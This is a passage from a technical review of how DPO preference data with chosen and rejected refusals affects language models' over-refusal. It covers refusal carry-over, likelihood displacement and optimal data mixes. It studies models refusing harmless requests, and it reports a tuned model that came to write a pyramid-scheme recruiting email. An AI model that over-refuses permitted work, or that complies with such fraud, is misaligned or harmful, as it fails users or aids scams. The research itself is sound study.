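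In the pool behind Trust-Align, chosen refusals outnumbered rejected ones by 4,281. The researchers then kept only the most severe half. Depending on how many of the unwarranted refusals were kept, the difference could have been anywhere from about +6,500 to −2,250, so it is unknown whether chosen or rejected refusals were more common in the remaining data.

### How far a change carries

The carry-over factor has a counterpart in the theory of neural networks. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that take both images and text, splits the effect of one training step on another input into three parts: the gradient of the loss on the training example, how sensitive the other input's response is to its own logits, and a kernel that links the two inputs. The kernel is the product of the two inputs' gradients, and it is large when parameter changes that move the logits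 on one input also move them on the other.

Direct observations of DPO fit this description. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) measured how the likelihood of responses changed after one training step on a single pair. The chosen response and others similar in meaning became more likely, the rejected response became less likely, and unrelated responses barely changed. With many pairs, the gradients from one pair affected related responses in others. Refusals of different requests are close in meaning and often in wording, so training on one may well affect another in this way, though the study did not examine refusals separately.

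Some researchers expect changes in refusal to carry over much more widely to other prompts. Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) argue in *D-STEER* that DPO shifts a model's activations along a small number of directions instead of rewriting its beliefs. If the shift were the same on every prompt, a change in refusal learned on some prompts would carry over fully to the rest.

*MetaSteer* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026) explains that a token's logit is the inner product of the network's final activations with that token's vector, so the gap between two tokens' logits depends on the difference between their vectors. Training on one pair of tokens therefore pushes the activations along that difference. When the pair changes from example to example, the paper notes, a further approximation is needed to get a common direction. Preference pairs with a stock refusal fall between these two cases,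 because the refusal's opening token stays the same while the answer's varies. Part of the direction should then be common to all of them.

The most detailed measurements come from research on safety tuning in general. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, trained models to refuse harmful requests and then tested them on harmless versions of the same requests. None of the training used rejected responses, so the results show how learned refusals spread to other requests, but not how the effect of rejecting a refusal spreads.

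One harmful training request was for the steps to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents. GPT-4o rewrote it as a request to access the cabinet "legally and securely", and then produced versions progressively further from the original. The most distant was only about how to obtain documents safely from an office. Xue and colleagues call the harmless cues that remain after this rewriting refusal triggers. The table gives refusal rates before and after SFT for a version of Llama 3 whose earlier safety training had been removed. In the last column, the loss on refusals was weighted 0.2 and the loss on helpful answers to benign prompts 0.8.

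| Harmless test prompt | Before SFT | SFT on refusals only | SFT on refusals and helpful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful intent removed | 3.6% | 100% | 71.4% |
| Paraphrased | 3.2% | 100% | 70.6% |
| One detail dropped | 3.2% | 99.6% | 64.3% |
| Several details dropped | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |

When the training data contained only refusals, carry-over was nearly complete, even to the most distant prompts. When the data also included helpful answers, carry-over decreased with distance, but the refusal rate was still 45% for a question about obtaining documents in an office, which is very high for such a question.

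Carry-over also depends on the training method. The same model, tuned on refusals and about 22,000 ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset, refused 95.8% of grade-school maths problems after SFT. After reinforcement learning with a rule-based reward for safe responses, it refused none of them. Yet after either method it refused more than 98% of the hard prompts in OR-Bench, an over-refusal benchmark. Xue and colleagues counted refusals by keyword, so the exact rates may be somewhat off, but keyword errors are unlikely to explain a gap between 95.8% and zero. DPO could behave differently from both methods, so a carry-over factor measured under SFT can't simply be used in the formula for preference pairs.

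Carry-over can be quite local. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on 256 harmful requests with responses that explained the danger without explicitly refusing. In five variants, one for each of the words "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" and "shoot", they added a stock refusal statement only to the roughly 51 responses whose requests contained that word. They tested each model on 50 harmless questions per word. This too was SFT with no rejected responses.

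Adding the statement to the "shoot" requests cut compliance on harmless "shoot" questions from 88% to 72%, while compliance on the "drug", "kill" and "steal" questions fell by at most two points. The other words showed a similar pattern, with drops of 6 to 24 points on the target word. The effect was mostly limited to the target word, but "money" was an exception. Compliance on "money" questions fell by 18 points, from 60% to 42%, in each of the four variants that targeted a different word, compared with 24 points when "money" was the target.

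### Whether the model can tell the prompts apart

If a model represents harmful and harmless prompts very differently, refusals learned on harmful prompts should mostly not spread to harmless ones. Lu and colleagues used a kernel to measure the similarity between groups of 25 prompts while training Qwen2.5-1.5B with SFT to refuse toxic requests. The similarity between toxic prompts and harmless ones that look toxic was high at the start and remained fairly stable, so SFT did not teach the model to separate them. The researchers also found that classifiers using internal features of recent models did not separate the two kinds satisfactorily. The kernel covers the logits of the whole vocabulary, though, so a high value doesn't show that the refusal's logit changes on both prompts.

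They then tried to reduce the similarity by training the early and middle layers, before the safety training, to give different activations to 250 toxic-looking prompts and 500 toxic ones. The similarity fell, and so did over-refusal. Qwen2.5-7B's compliance with OR-Bench prompts rose from 34% to 71%, while its rate of safe responses to harmful requests barely changed, from 95% to 94%. Llama-3-8B's compliance rose from 59% to 85%. Adding the toxic-looking prompts to the SFT data with helpful answers instead raised Qwen's compliance to only 53% and did not improve Llama's on this benchmark. This is fairly good evidence that similarity between prompts is a cause of over-refusal.

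The choice of harmless examples also affects over-refusal. Xue and colleagues replaced the 22,000 Alpaca examples with 248 helpful answers to prompts they had built from the refusal triggers. After SFT, the Llama 3 model refused 1% of the maths problems instead of 95.8%. It also refused 21% of Koala prompts (ordinary user requests) instead of 57%, which was still more than the 5% it refused before training. When they built the harmless examples from the more distant rewrites, the model refused 55% and 60% of Koala prompts. The closer examples made the model somewhat less safe, however. Attacks on SorryBench, a set of harmful requests, succeeded 8.0% of the time with the closer examples, compared with 3.5% and 4.2% with the distant ones.

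For preference data, this suggests placing answer-over-refusal pairs on harmless prompts that resemble the harmful ones in the same dataset. The formula implies the same, because the effect of chosen refusals carries over most strongly to those prompts. Rejecting refusals only on questions such as what the capital of Australia is could do little to prevent over-refusal on the Linux prompt. None of these studies tested this with rejected refusals, and pairs on prompts similar to harmful ones could also weaken correct refusals more than pairs on less similar prompts would.

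### Stock phrases

A shared template is what allows a single logit to matter on many prompts, so stock phrasing should make carry-over worse. Kim and Kim tested this by fine-tuning base models on 1,024 general instructions and 256 harmful requests. The requests and the general examples stayed the same, while the form of the response to the harmful requests varied. These are compliance rates for Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of harmless prompts that look harmful:

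| Response to harmful requests in training | XSTest | OKTest |
|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then an explanation | 39% | 41% |
| Stock refusal only | 48% | 44% |
| One of 15 refusal wordings, then an explanation | 55% | 55% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then an explanation | 44% | 46% |
| Explanation only | 71% | 60% |

Fifteen wordings did better than one, which supports the idea that a fixed template increases carry-over. More surprisingly, the polite opening was nearly as harmful as the stock refusal, even though it contains no refusal. Kim and Kim added it only to the safety examples, so the model could still have learned to associate it with the cautious explanations that followed. The problem seems to be the regular opening as much as the words of refusal. Moving the stock refusal to the end of the response raised compliance on XSTest from 39% to 60%.

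In every row of the table, models complied with 2% to 6% of direct harmful requests. The models trained on explanations alone had therefore learned to separate many harmless prompts from harmful ones, even though they were trained on the same requests as the others. When asked how to blow up a balloon, for example, the model trained on stock refusals declined, while the one trained only on explanations explained how. Evidently, a model may be able to make a distinction that its training doesn't encourage it to make. Explanations that named the specific danger increased compliance on XSTest further, to 80%, compared with 66% for generic explanations, but made the models slightly less safe.

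If these findings apply to preference pairs, a fixed template would be risky as a chosen response, because each use would make the same opening more likely on many prompts. Rejecting a template might be unusually effective for the same reason. A few hundred pairs that reject "I'm sorry, but I can't" could make that opening less likely on thousands of prompts outside the dataset, including harmful prompts where it is the right response. If a model refuses a harmful request with probability 0.5 and carry-over lowers the refusal's logit by 1, that probability falls to 0.27. Rejecting refusals on harmless prompts while choosing them on similar harmful ones provides a training signal for distinguishing the two, which neither kind of pair provides alone.

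## Pairs in which both answers are refusals

Pairs in which both answers are refusals don't change the difference between the number of chosen and rejected refusals, but they can still greatly change a model's chance of refusing. In the main experiment on a dataset made up mostly of these pairs, one model's refusal rate fell by 41 percentage points.

Two-refusal pairs are common when developers sample both responses from the model they are about to train. If a model refuses a prompt 90% of the time, both responses will be refusals in 81% of the pairs sampled for that prompt. The judge must still prefer one response, perhaps for its tone or because it offers an alternative. Both refusals are mistakes if the prompt is harmless, though either may be acceptable if it is harmful.

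### Why the direction is not fixed

Suppose a model can respond to a prompt only with an answer or with one of two refusals. As before, training raises the chosen logit by 1 and lowers the rejected logit by 1. The result depends on how likely each refusal was at the start (figures rounded):

| | Chosen refusal | Rejected refusal | Answer | Total refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal refusals, before | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
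| Equal refusals, after | 0.76 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| Rejected one dominant, before | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Rejected one dominant, after | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.73 |

When both responses in a pair are refusals, training changes the probability of a compliant answer only through its effect on the two refusals. If the refusals start out equally likely, the chosen one gains more probability than the rejected one loses, so the compliant answer becomes less likely. If the rejected refusal starts out with most of the probability of refusing, training lowers its probability, and some of what it loses goes to the compliant answer.

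The fall in the second case is temporary. If each logit shifts by $s$, total refusal ends above its starting value if the rejected refusal was initially less than $e^s$ times as probable as the chosen one. At $s=1$ that threshold is 2.7, and the rejected refusal was seven times as probable, so the total fell. At $s=2$ the threshold is 7.4, and the total is back up to 0.81. In this idealised model, enough training on a two-refusal pair always makes refusing more likely, and the chosen refusal gains probability at every step. In experiments on real models, such training has made refusing less likely and lowered the probability of the chosen refusal.

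### Training on refusals of harmful requests

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, tried to make two moderately safe models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse harmful requests more often. Each model responded twice to each of 435 requests from SorryBench, and a judge model labelled the responses as refusals or non-refusals. A refusal was always preferred to a non-refusal, and a reward model broke ties, although breaking them at random gave similar results. They then trained each model with DPO for one pass over 85% of its own pairs.

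More than 70% of the prompts produced two refusals. If Llama had been equally likely to refuse every prompt, at its average rate of 74.4%, only about 55% of prompts would have produced two refusals. Its refusals were therefore concentrated on particular prompts.

On the training prompts, DPO lowered Gemma's refusal rate from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates fell similarly on the held-out prompts. In one example, a user asked for an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme. Llama's two original responses both declined briefly and ended with the same offer to help with something else. After training on a preference between them, Llama wrote the email.

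When Razin and colleagues trained only on pairs of two refusals, refusal rates dropped much as they had on the full dataset. The same happened when they trained only on pairs of two non-refusals, so rejected refusals were not the only cause. The drop from two-refusal pairs is harder to explain, since nothing in those pairs favours complying, whereas the chosen response in a pair of non-refusals is compliant.

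The researchers used the largest learning rate that kept training stable, so a lower one might have caused a smaller drop. Training was also short. One pass over about 370 pairs, with 32 pairs per update, is about 12 updates, so the experiment doesn't show whether refusals would have recovered later. The most important limitation for over-refusal is that all of the prompts were harmful, so the refusals that disappeared were mostly correct. The experiment did not measure whether the models also refused fewer harmless requests.

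### How a chosen response loses probability

Razin and colleagues call the underlying effect likelihood displacement, in which the average log-probability of the chosen responses falls even as the DPO loss falls. They call the displacement benign if the probability goes to responses that are about as good, such as another wording of the same refusal, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones, such as compliance with a harmful request.

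The idealised model cannot produce this effect because it treats each logit as a separate dial. In a real model, every logit depends on the same final activations $h$. For a pair of single tokens, a training step of size $\eta$ moves $h$ along the difference between their vectors, $w_c-w_r$, so the logit of any token with vector $w_k$ changes by

$$\eta\, w_k\cdot(w_c-w_r).$$

Here is an invented example with $\eta=0.25$, in which the first number in each vector stands for disagreement and the second for emphasis:

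| Token | Vector | Change in logit | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | (2, 1) | −1 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Never (rejected) | (3, 3) | −2.25 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Yes | (−2, −1) | +1 | 0.05 | 0.30 |

The loss falls because "No" has gained relative to "Never". But the step pushes $h$ away from emphatic disagreement, which lowers "No" too and raises "Yes". The chosen logit falls whenever $w_c\cdot w_r$ is greater than $\lVert w_c\rVert^2$ (here, 9 > 5). Training also changes the token vectors, which raises the chosen logit, so displacement happens only when the overlap is large enough to outweigh that increase.

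Real models behaved somewhat like this when Razin and colleagues trained them, one prompt at a time, to prefer "No" over "Never". In OLMo-1B, the largest drop in the probability of "No" was from 0.85 to 0.01. After five steps, the probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.40 on average. This shift to the opposite meaning was brief, however. By step 25, the biggest gain was for "no" with a space in front of it, which is the same answer written differently.

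An earlier explanation, from Ren and Sutherland (2024), was that lowering the probability of a rejected response moves that probability to whatever the model already finds most likely. Razin and colleagues showed that this can't be the full explanation. In the setting that Ren and Sutherland analysed, the activations are fixed, and the log-probability of a single-token chosen response changes at a rate proportional to $1-p_c+p_r$, which is never negative. The same holds in the idealised model above. The total probability of refusal falls there from 0.80 to 0.73, but the probability of the chosen refusal rises from 0.10 to 0.37, so the fall is not likelihood displacement.

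### A score for finding similar pairs

For longer responses, the model's activations while writing them matter too. If the model is in a similar state throughout two refusals, a change that makes one less likely tends to make the other less likely as well. Razin and colleagues add up the final activations from which the model predicts each token of the chosen response, giving $H_c$, and do the same for the rejected response, giving $H_r$. Their centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

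$$\text{CHES}=H_c\cdot H_r-\lVert H_c\rVert^2.$$

A higher score predicts more displacement. The score has the same form as the condition for single tokens, but uses activations instead of token vectors. It also simplifies the exact expression, which gives each combination of positions its own coefficient. Those coefficients can be positive or negative, but the score sets them all to 1. In the models and datasets that the researchers checked, over 69% of the coefficients were positive on average.

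Computing the score takes one pass through the data and no training. To test it, the researchers ranked pairs from UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and trained models on subsets of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. The log-probability of the chosen responses fell more in higher-scoring subsets and rose in the lowest-scoring ones. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict displacement. Two refusals that share few words may therefore still cause displacement.

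The score tends to be higher when the rejected response is longer than the chosen one. For SorryBench, the researchers corrected for this by dividing the first term by the product of the two lengths and the second by the square of the chosen response's length. After this correction, pairs of two refusals or two non-refusals tended to score higher than pairs with one of each.

### What filtering achieved

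Razin and colleagues compared DPO on all of the SorryBench pairs with three alternatives. In one, they kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores. In another, they kept every pair but added an SFT term to the loss, which directly rewards a higher probability for the chosen response. The last used new pairs, each with a human-labelled refusal as the chosen response and a human-labelled non-refusal as the rejected one, both written by a range of other models. The middle columns give the mean change in the log-probability of the chosen responses:

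| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
| All pairs, with an SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 | Did not fall |
| Lowest-scoring 5% | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose, by more than with the SFT term |
| Human-labelled pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | Did not fall |

With the filtered pairs, the models refused more often even though the chosen refusals still lost a lot of probability. Most of that probability must have gone to other refusals. A developer who tracks only the log-probability of the chosen response would see a similar warning in the first and third rows, although one model became less safe and the other safer.

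The score itself may not have been needed. The lowest-scoring pairs mostly contained one refusal and one non-refusal, so filtering changed the data from mainly refusals preferred over other refusals to mainly refusals preferred over harmful answers. Dropping every pair with two responses of the same kind might have worked as well. Filtering also left only about 18 pairs, less than one batch, and the comparison did not include a random 5% of the pairs. Less training could explain why refusals stopped falling, though not why they rose. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, but the refusal rate dropped again when more were kept.

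Pairs that prefer an answer to a refusal on a harmless prompt contain one response of each kind. Based on the score, they should usually cause less displacement than pairs of two refusals, which is mildly reassuring for over-refusal.

### What later work adds

Researchers have since reported falls in the probability of chosen responses in other settings, although "displacement" can refer to different things. *ACPO* (2026) tracked DPO in models that take images and text. The reward for the chosen response, which DPO defines as $\beta\Delta_c$, rose at first and then declined to about +2, while the reward for the rejected response fell to −25. If *ACPO* uses that definition, the chosen response was still more likely than under the reference model. Razin and colleagues define displacement by comparing the end of training with the start, so this fall from a mid-training peak would not count.

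Similarity between the two responses remains a leading explanation for displacement, although a review in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) says only that similar pairs might contribute more than others. The form of the penalty for moving away from the reference model also matters. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) considers penalties built from a function $f(t)$, where $t$ is the ratio of a response's new probability to its old one. To resist displacement, $f$ must have its lowest point at $t=1$ or above. DPO's usual penalty corresponds to $f(t)=t\log t$, which is lowest at about 0.37, so it does not meet this condition. The condition is necessary but has not been proven sufficient, and the theory describes the optimal solution, not how the model changes during training.

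There is more disagreement about the remedy. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) found that the decline of chosen responses was largely absent with an SFT term in the loss, which agrees with the second row of the table, but it did not run the same training without the term. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) argues against discarding difficult pairs. Its method, MixDPO, keeps them and relies on a training curriculum, and on UltraFeedback it outperformed two losses designed to prevent displacement. That test measured general answer quality, where a difficult pair may still contain a useful distinction. There is much less to learn from a preference between two equally good refusals of a harmful request, so the case for dropping such a pair is stronger.

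### Whether rejected refusals can raise over-refusal

No known experiment shows that rejecting refusals raises over-refusal on harmless prompts. The nearest result comes from Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026), in *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, and its pairs prefer an answer to a refusal instead of one refusal to another. After SFT on a mixture of helpful answers and refusals, they trained Arabic-capable models with DPO on 10,000 harmful and 10,000 benign prompts. The harmful prompts had a refusal as the chosen response and a harmful answer as the rejected one. On the benign prompts, the chosen response was a helpful answer and the rejected one was a refusal. They then measured refusals on 10,823 benign and 1,254 harmful prompts written by people:

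| Model | Benign prompts refused: after SFT | After DPO | Harmful prompts refused: after SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.6% | 13.7% | 92.4% | 89.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 22.6% | 17.9% | 92.8% | 86.1% |
| ALLaM-7B | 16.5% | 16.3% | 92.3% | 88.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 22.0% | 31.3% | 92.8% | 96.2% |

Over-refusal rose by 9.3 points in Llama, but the rejected refusals probably didn't cause the increase. Zbib and colleagues also trained with a second version of the data, in which both responses to each benign prompt were helpful answers. After training on this version, Llama refused 29.5% of benign prompts in one run and 74.8% in another. Both versions included the same 10,000 chosen refusals on harmful prompts, which are a likelier cause. Each DPO result comes from a single random seed, and the gap between those two Llama runs shows how unstable the training could be.

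The comparison between the two versions is closer to the test that over-refusal research needs, because only the benign pairs differ. Across the four models in the table, replacing the rejected helpful answers with refusals lowered the refusal rate on benign prompts by a median of 0.41 points. A drop was expected, but a much larger one, because the replacement takes the count of chosen minus rejected refusals from +10,000 to 0. The effect may be small because the rejected refusals were worded unlike the models' own, so making them less likely had little effect on the models' usual refusals. A median of four models can also hide a large change in one of them.

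There is not even this much evidence for two-refusal pairs on harmless prompts. The rise from 0.80 to 0.86 in the idealised model is only a possibility, and the results on harmful prompts suggest the opposite. A direct test would use harmless prompts that a model refuses twice. It would train one copy of the model on its preferences between the two refusals, and another on the same pairs with the chosen refusal replaced by a correct answer, which is the response the developer wants.

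## How much the rejected side matters compared with the chosen side

A developer who wants less over-refusal can improve the chosen responses, the rejected responses or both. Papers on DPO disagree about which side matters more. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, argue that the quality of the chosen responses matters most, while *Rethinking DPO* argues that the rejected response dominates the loss. Neither paper covers refusals, but a formula from Pan and colleagues gives a fairly clear prediction about them.

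### The case for the chosen side

For a given prompt, let $c(y)$ be the share of chosen responses that are $y$, and $r(y)$ the share of rejected responses that are $y$. Pan and colleagues assume that the chosen and rejected responses are independent draws from these two distributions. With unlimited data, the model that minimises the DPO loss is then

$$p^*(y)\propto q(y)\left(\frac{c(y)}{r(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

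where $q$ is the reference model, as before. This is the population optimum. To check it, take any two responses $a$ and $b$. Pairs that prefer $a$ to $b$ occur with frequency $c(a)r(b)$, and pairs that prefer $b$ to $a$ with frequency $c(b)r(a)$. The loss on these pairs is lowest when $\sigma(d)$ equals the fraction of them that prefer $a$, so

$$e^d=\frac{c(a)/r(a)}{c(b)/r(b)}.$$

Since $d$ is $\beta$ times the difference between the two log-ratios $\log(p/q)$, raising both sides to the power $1/\beta$ gives the formula. A single model satisfies this condition for every pair of responses, so it minimises the whole loss.

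Pan and colleagues infer that the chosen responses limit how good the model can become. If $\beta=1$ and the rejected responses come from the reference model, the formula reduces to $p^*=c$, and the model reproduces the chosen responses. To argue that the rejected side matters less, they imagine two rejected distributions that differ only on rarely chosen responses. The ratio $c/r$ can be small for those responses under both distributions, so the two tuned models would be similar.

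Suppose a response makes up 1% of the chosen side and either 10% or 40% of the rejected side. With $\beta=0.1$, the formula multiplies its probability by $10^{-10}$ or about $10^{-16}$, respectively, before rescaling, so it practically disappears in both cases. The argument holds only if the response is more common on the rejected side. If its rejected share were 0.5%, the multiplier would be about 1,000.

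For their main experiment, Pan and colleagues took prompts from UltraFeedback and gave each one five responses, which a reward model ranked from worst to best. They trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model that had been through SFT but not preference tuning, on different pairings of these responses. They tested it on AlpacaEval 2, which measures how often a judge model prefers its answers to a fixed set of answers, with a correction for length. Before this training, the model scored 12.7%.

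| Quality of the varied response | Rejected varied, chosen always best | Chosen varied, rejected always worst |
|---|---|---|
| Worst | 36.5% | – |
| Low | 34.5% | 25.8% |
| Medium | 34.2% | 26.7% |
| High | 33.6% | 30.9% |
| Best | – | 36.5% |

Varying the rejected response changed the score by 2.9 points, while varying the chosen one changed it by 10.7. The two effects were closer on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, at 3.6 points for the rejected response and 6.1 for the chosen one. Pan and colleagues describe scores rising steadily on every benchmark as the chosen responses improved, but scores on grade-school maths and instruction following dipped slightly at the medium tier.

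In a more tightly controlled comparison, they kept the chosen responses identical and swapped the rejected ones to widen the reward gap, which added only 0.8 to 1.4 points on AlpacaEval 2. Using better chosen responses while holding the gap roughly constant added 7.1 to 8.7 points.

The rejected side matters even less if the rejected responses come from the model as it trains. The gradient of $\log p(y)$ averages zero over a model's own samples, so for small $\beta$ the rejected term nearly cancels and DPO is close to SFT on the chosen responses. In the experiment, the two methods scored 37.6% and 35.8%. Under these conditions, rejecting the model's current refusals would add little to the effect of the chosen answers. But most preference datasets are fixed before training starts, and the rejected term stops canceling once the model differs from whatever produced the rejected responses.

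### The case for the rejected side

*Rethinking DPO* plots the loss on a single pair in which the chosen response has a reference probability of 0.4 and the rejected response 0.1. The chosen response's probability can rise by at most a factor of 2.5 before it reaches 1, while the rejected response's probability can fall by any factor. Because the loss depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, most of the possible reduction in loss comes from the rejected side.

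The paper also notes that the derivative of the loss with respect to the rejected probability contains the factor $1/p(y_r)$, which grows without limit as that probability falls. This factor overstates the imbalance because a network adjusts logits, and changing a logit changes a small probability by an amount roughly proportional to that probability, which cancels the factor. The rejected side dominates because it has further to move, rather than because it gets a larger gradient through the logits.

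To observe this in a language model, the researchers trained a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters on 1% of UltraFeedback for 100 passes. The probability of the rejected responses fell sharply, but the probability of the chosen ones also fell (likelihood displacement). The researchers chose this extreme setting, with many passes over little data, to make the dynamics visible.

They propose Bounded DPO (BDPO), which replaces the rejected response's probability in the loss with a mixture:

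$$p(y_r)\;\rightarrow\;\lambda p(y_r)+(1-\lambda)q(y_r)$$

At $\lambda=0.5$, reducing the rejected response's probability to zero only halves this quantity, and after that the loss can fall only if the chosen response becomes more likely. The paper proves that, for a single pair, the chosen response keeps at least half its original probability if the loss falls at every step. On an instruction-following benchmark, BDPO scored 27.2 against 25.3 for DPO with the small Qwen model, and 74.3 against 72.7 with a 7-billion-parameter model. Each score comes from a single run.

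The bound could be a drawback when the rejected response is a refusal. With $\lambda=0.5$, BDPO initially pushes down the refusal's log-probability half as strongly as DPO does for a pair of the same weight. Once the refusal is a tenth as likely as under the reference model, the push is about one-eleventh as strong as DPO's. BDPO would then rely mainly on making the chosen answer more likely, which also makes refusals less likely, including ones worded differently from those in the data. Whether BDPO reduces over-refusal more or less than DPO is an open question.

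The two positions are largely compatible. Pan and colleagues study which half of the data does more to improve the trained model, while *Rethinking DPO* examines where the reduction in loss comes from. The formula also needs some overlap between the chosen and rejected sides to give a finite value for every response. If a correct answer is always chosen and never rejected, $c/r$ is infinite and the loss has no minimum. It keeps falling as the probability of the rejected responses approaches zero, as *Rethinking DPO* describes. Pairs that prefer answers to refusals on answerable prompts usually lack this overlap.

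### When a change on the rejected side is decisive

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) found that the quality of the chosen responses does not always limit how good the trained model can become. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback pairs after removing responses from models that were about as strong as it or stronger. SFT on the remaining chosen responses lowered its average benchmark score from 63.9 to 56.1, but DPO on the same pairs raised it to 64.5. They concluded that once the chosen response is not much worse than the model's own, the gap between the chosen and rejected responses matters most. Pan and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion with the same Tülu model that Geng and colleagues used for their larger experiments.

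Geng and colleagues also ran a toy experiment in which only the rejected side changed. The chosen responses always had three bold section headings, and the model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, wrote 5.9 on average before training. When the rejected responses also had three headings, it wrote 6.1 after DPO. When they had two, it wrote 81.1, making nearly every word a heading. The rejected side can therefore determine how often a model does something, even if it has little influence on overall quality. Refusing is more like adding headings than like overall quality, because it is a specific behaviour that can be present on one side of the data and absent from the other.

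General quality also suffers if the rejected response is too good. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, sampled 200 responses per prompt and scored them with a reward model. They picked seven responses: the lowest-scoring, the highest-scoring, and those nearest the mean and one or two standard deviations either side of it. Training four models on all 21 possible pairings gave 84 tuned models. The table gives AlpacaEval 2 scores when the chosen response was always the highest-scoring one:

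| Rejected response | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 16.8% | 43.1% | 15.9% | 33.5% |
| 2 s.d. below mean | 19.1% | 48.1% | 19.6% | 34.2% |
| 1 s.d. below mean | 18.6% | 47.8% | 17.3% | 31.7% |
| Mean | 17.8% | 47.7% | 17.3% | 28.9% |
| 1 s.d. above mean | 17.6% | 38.1% | 16.1% | 23.3% |
| 2 s.d. above mean | 10.6% | 25.9% | 8.0% | 19.8% |

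All four models performed best when trained with a rejected response two standard deviations below the mean score. Using the lowest-scoring response gave the lowest training loss but a worse model, which Xiao and colleagues suspect is due to overfitting. Pan and colleagues got their best AlpacaEval 2 result by rejecting the worst response, but they picked it from only five, and the worst of five is usually much less extreme than the worst of 200. Xiao and colleagues themselves recommend rejecting the worst of five random samples.

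That recommendation could change how many refusals the data contain. Suppose a model refuses a harmless prompt 2% of the time and the reward model always scores refusals lowest. The worst of 200 responses will be a refusal 98% of the time, but the worst of five only about 10% of the time. A developer who switches from the worst of 200 to the worst of five to improve general quality would unintentionally remove most of the rejected refusals. Whether that matters depends on how differently models behave when trained with few rejected refusals rather than none.

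### Refusals in the population optimum

The population optimum can show how many rejected refusals are needed. Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, derived the best rejected distribution for reaching a target model $t$, assuming that the chosen responses come from the reference model:

$$r(y)\propto q(y)\left(\frac{q(y)}{t(y)}\right)^{\beta}$$

Substituting this into the formula from Pan and colleagues, with $c=q$, gives $p^*=t$, so the two results agree. In a small synthetic test, Won and colleagues generated pairs using their formula, and DPO recovered the target more closely than the other losses they tried.

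Suppose the reference model refuses an answerable prompt 20% of the time and the developer wants 2%. Treating all answers as one response, with $\beta=0.1$, the best rejected distribution contains 24% refusals. That is only slightly more than the 20% on the chosen side, because a small $\beta$ greatly magnifies the difference. But the calculation requires a fifth of the chosen responses to be refusals, and few developers would knowingly choose a refusal for a prompt the model can answer. The optimum is quite different without them. Here are some other mixes for the same prompt:

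| Refusals among chosen responses | Refusals among rejected responses | Refusal probability at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 0 |
| 0% | 1% | 0 |
| 0% | 0% | Not determined |
| 5% | 6% | 0.04 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.20 |
| 5% | 4% | 0.72 |

If refusals are never chosen, any positive share of them on the rejected side gives the same optimum. This holds even if the chosen and rejected responses are not independent, because refusals lose every pair they appear in, so no pair limits how far their probability falls. Whether the rejected responses include any refusals therefore matters more than the exact share of refusals. Pan and colleagues' argument from two rejected distributions applies well when that share drops from 30% to 1%, but not when it drops from 1% to zero.

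With no refusals on either side, the ratio is 0/0 and the data don't constrain the refusal rate. Suppose the chosen answer is correct, the rejected one is wrong, and the model's only alternative is to refuse. A model that gives the two answers probabilities of 0.80 and 0.10 refuses 10% of the time, while one that gives them 0.48 and 0.06 refuses 46% of the time. The DPO loss is identical because both models make the correct answer eight times as likely as the wrong one.

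Training can change the probability of a response that is absent from the data, even though that probability is unconstrained. Pan and colleagues state a theorem that it stays the same, but their proof updates each response's log-ratio separately and does not rescale the probabilities to sum to 1. Rescaling them can change an absent refusal's probability, as in the earlier example with three responses. In a real network, training on some responses also affects the probabilities of others. In the experiment with headings, the model learned to write responses with 81 headings, although neither side of the data contained any such responses.

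The last three rows of the table show that the share of refusals among the rejected answers matters a great deal when some chosen answers are also refusals. A few chosen refusals could enter the data because a judge prefers a polite refusal to a clumsy answer, or because an auditor wrongly labels a question as unanswerable. With those refusals present, reducing the rejected share from 6% to 4% raises the optimal refusal rate from 4% to 72%. Removing mistaken refusals from the chosen side would prevent this, and in that sense the chosen side matters more.

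The calculation changes when a developer samples two responses from the same model and a judge picks the better one, because the two sides are no longer independent. If the judge follows the Bradley-Terry model, the optimum depends on how often an answer beats a refusal, not on how often refusals are sampled. If an answer wins 95% of the time, the optimal odds of refusing fall by a factor of $19^{1/\beta}$. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) caution in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* that this independence from sampling is fragile, because it relies on the Bradley-Terry assumption. They also assume that every response has some chance of being sampled, so refusals must still be sampled sometimes.

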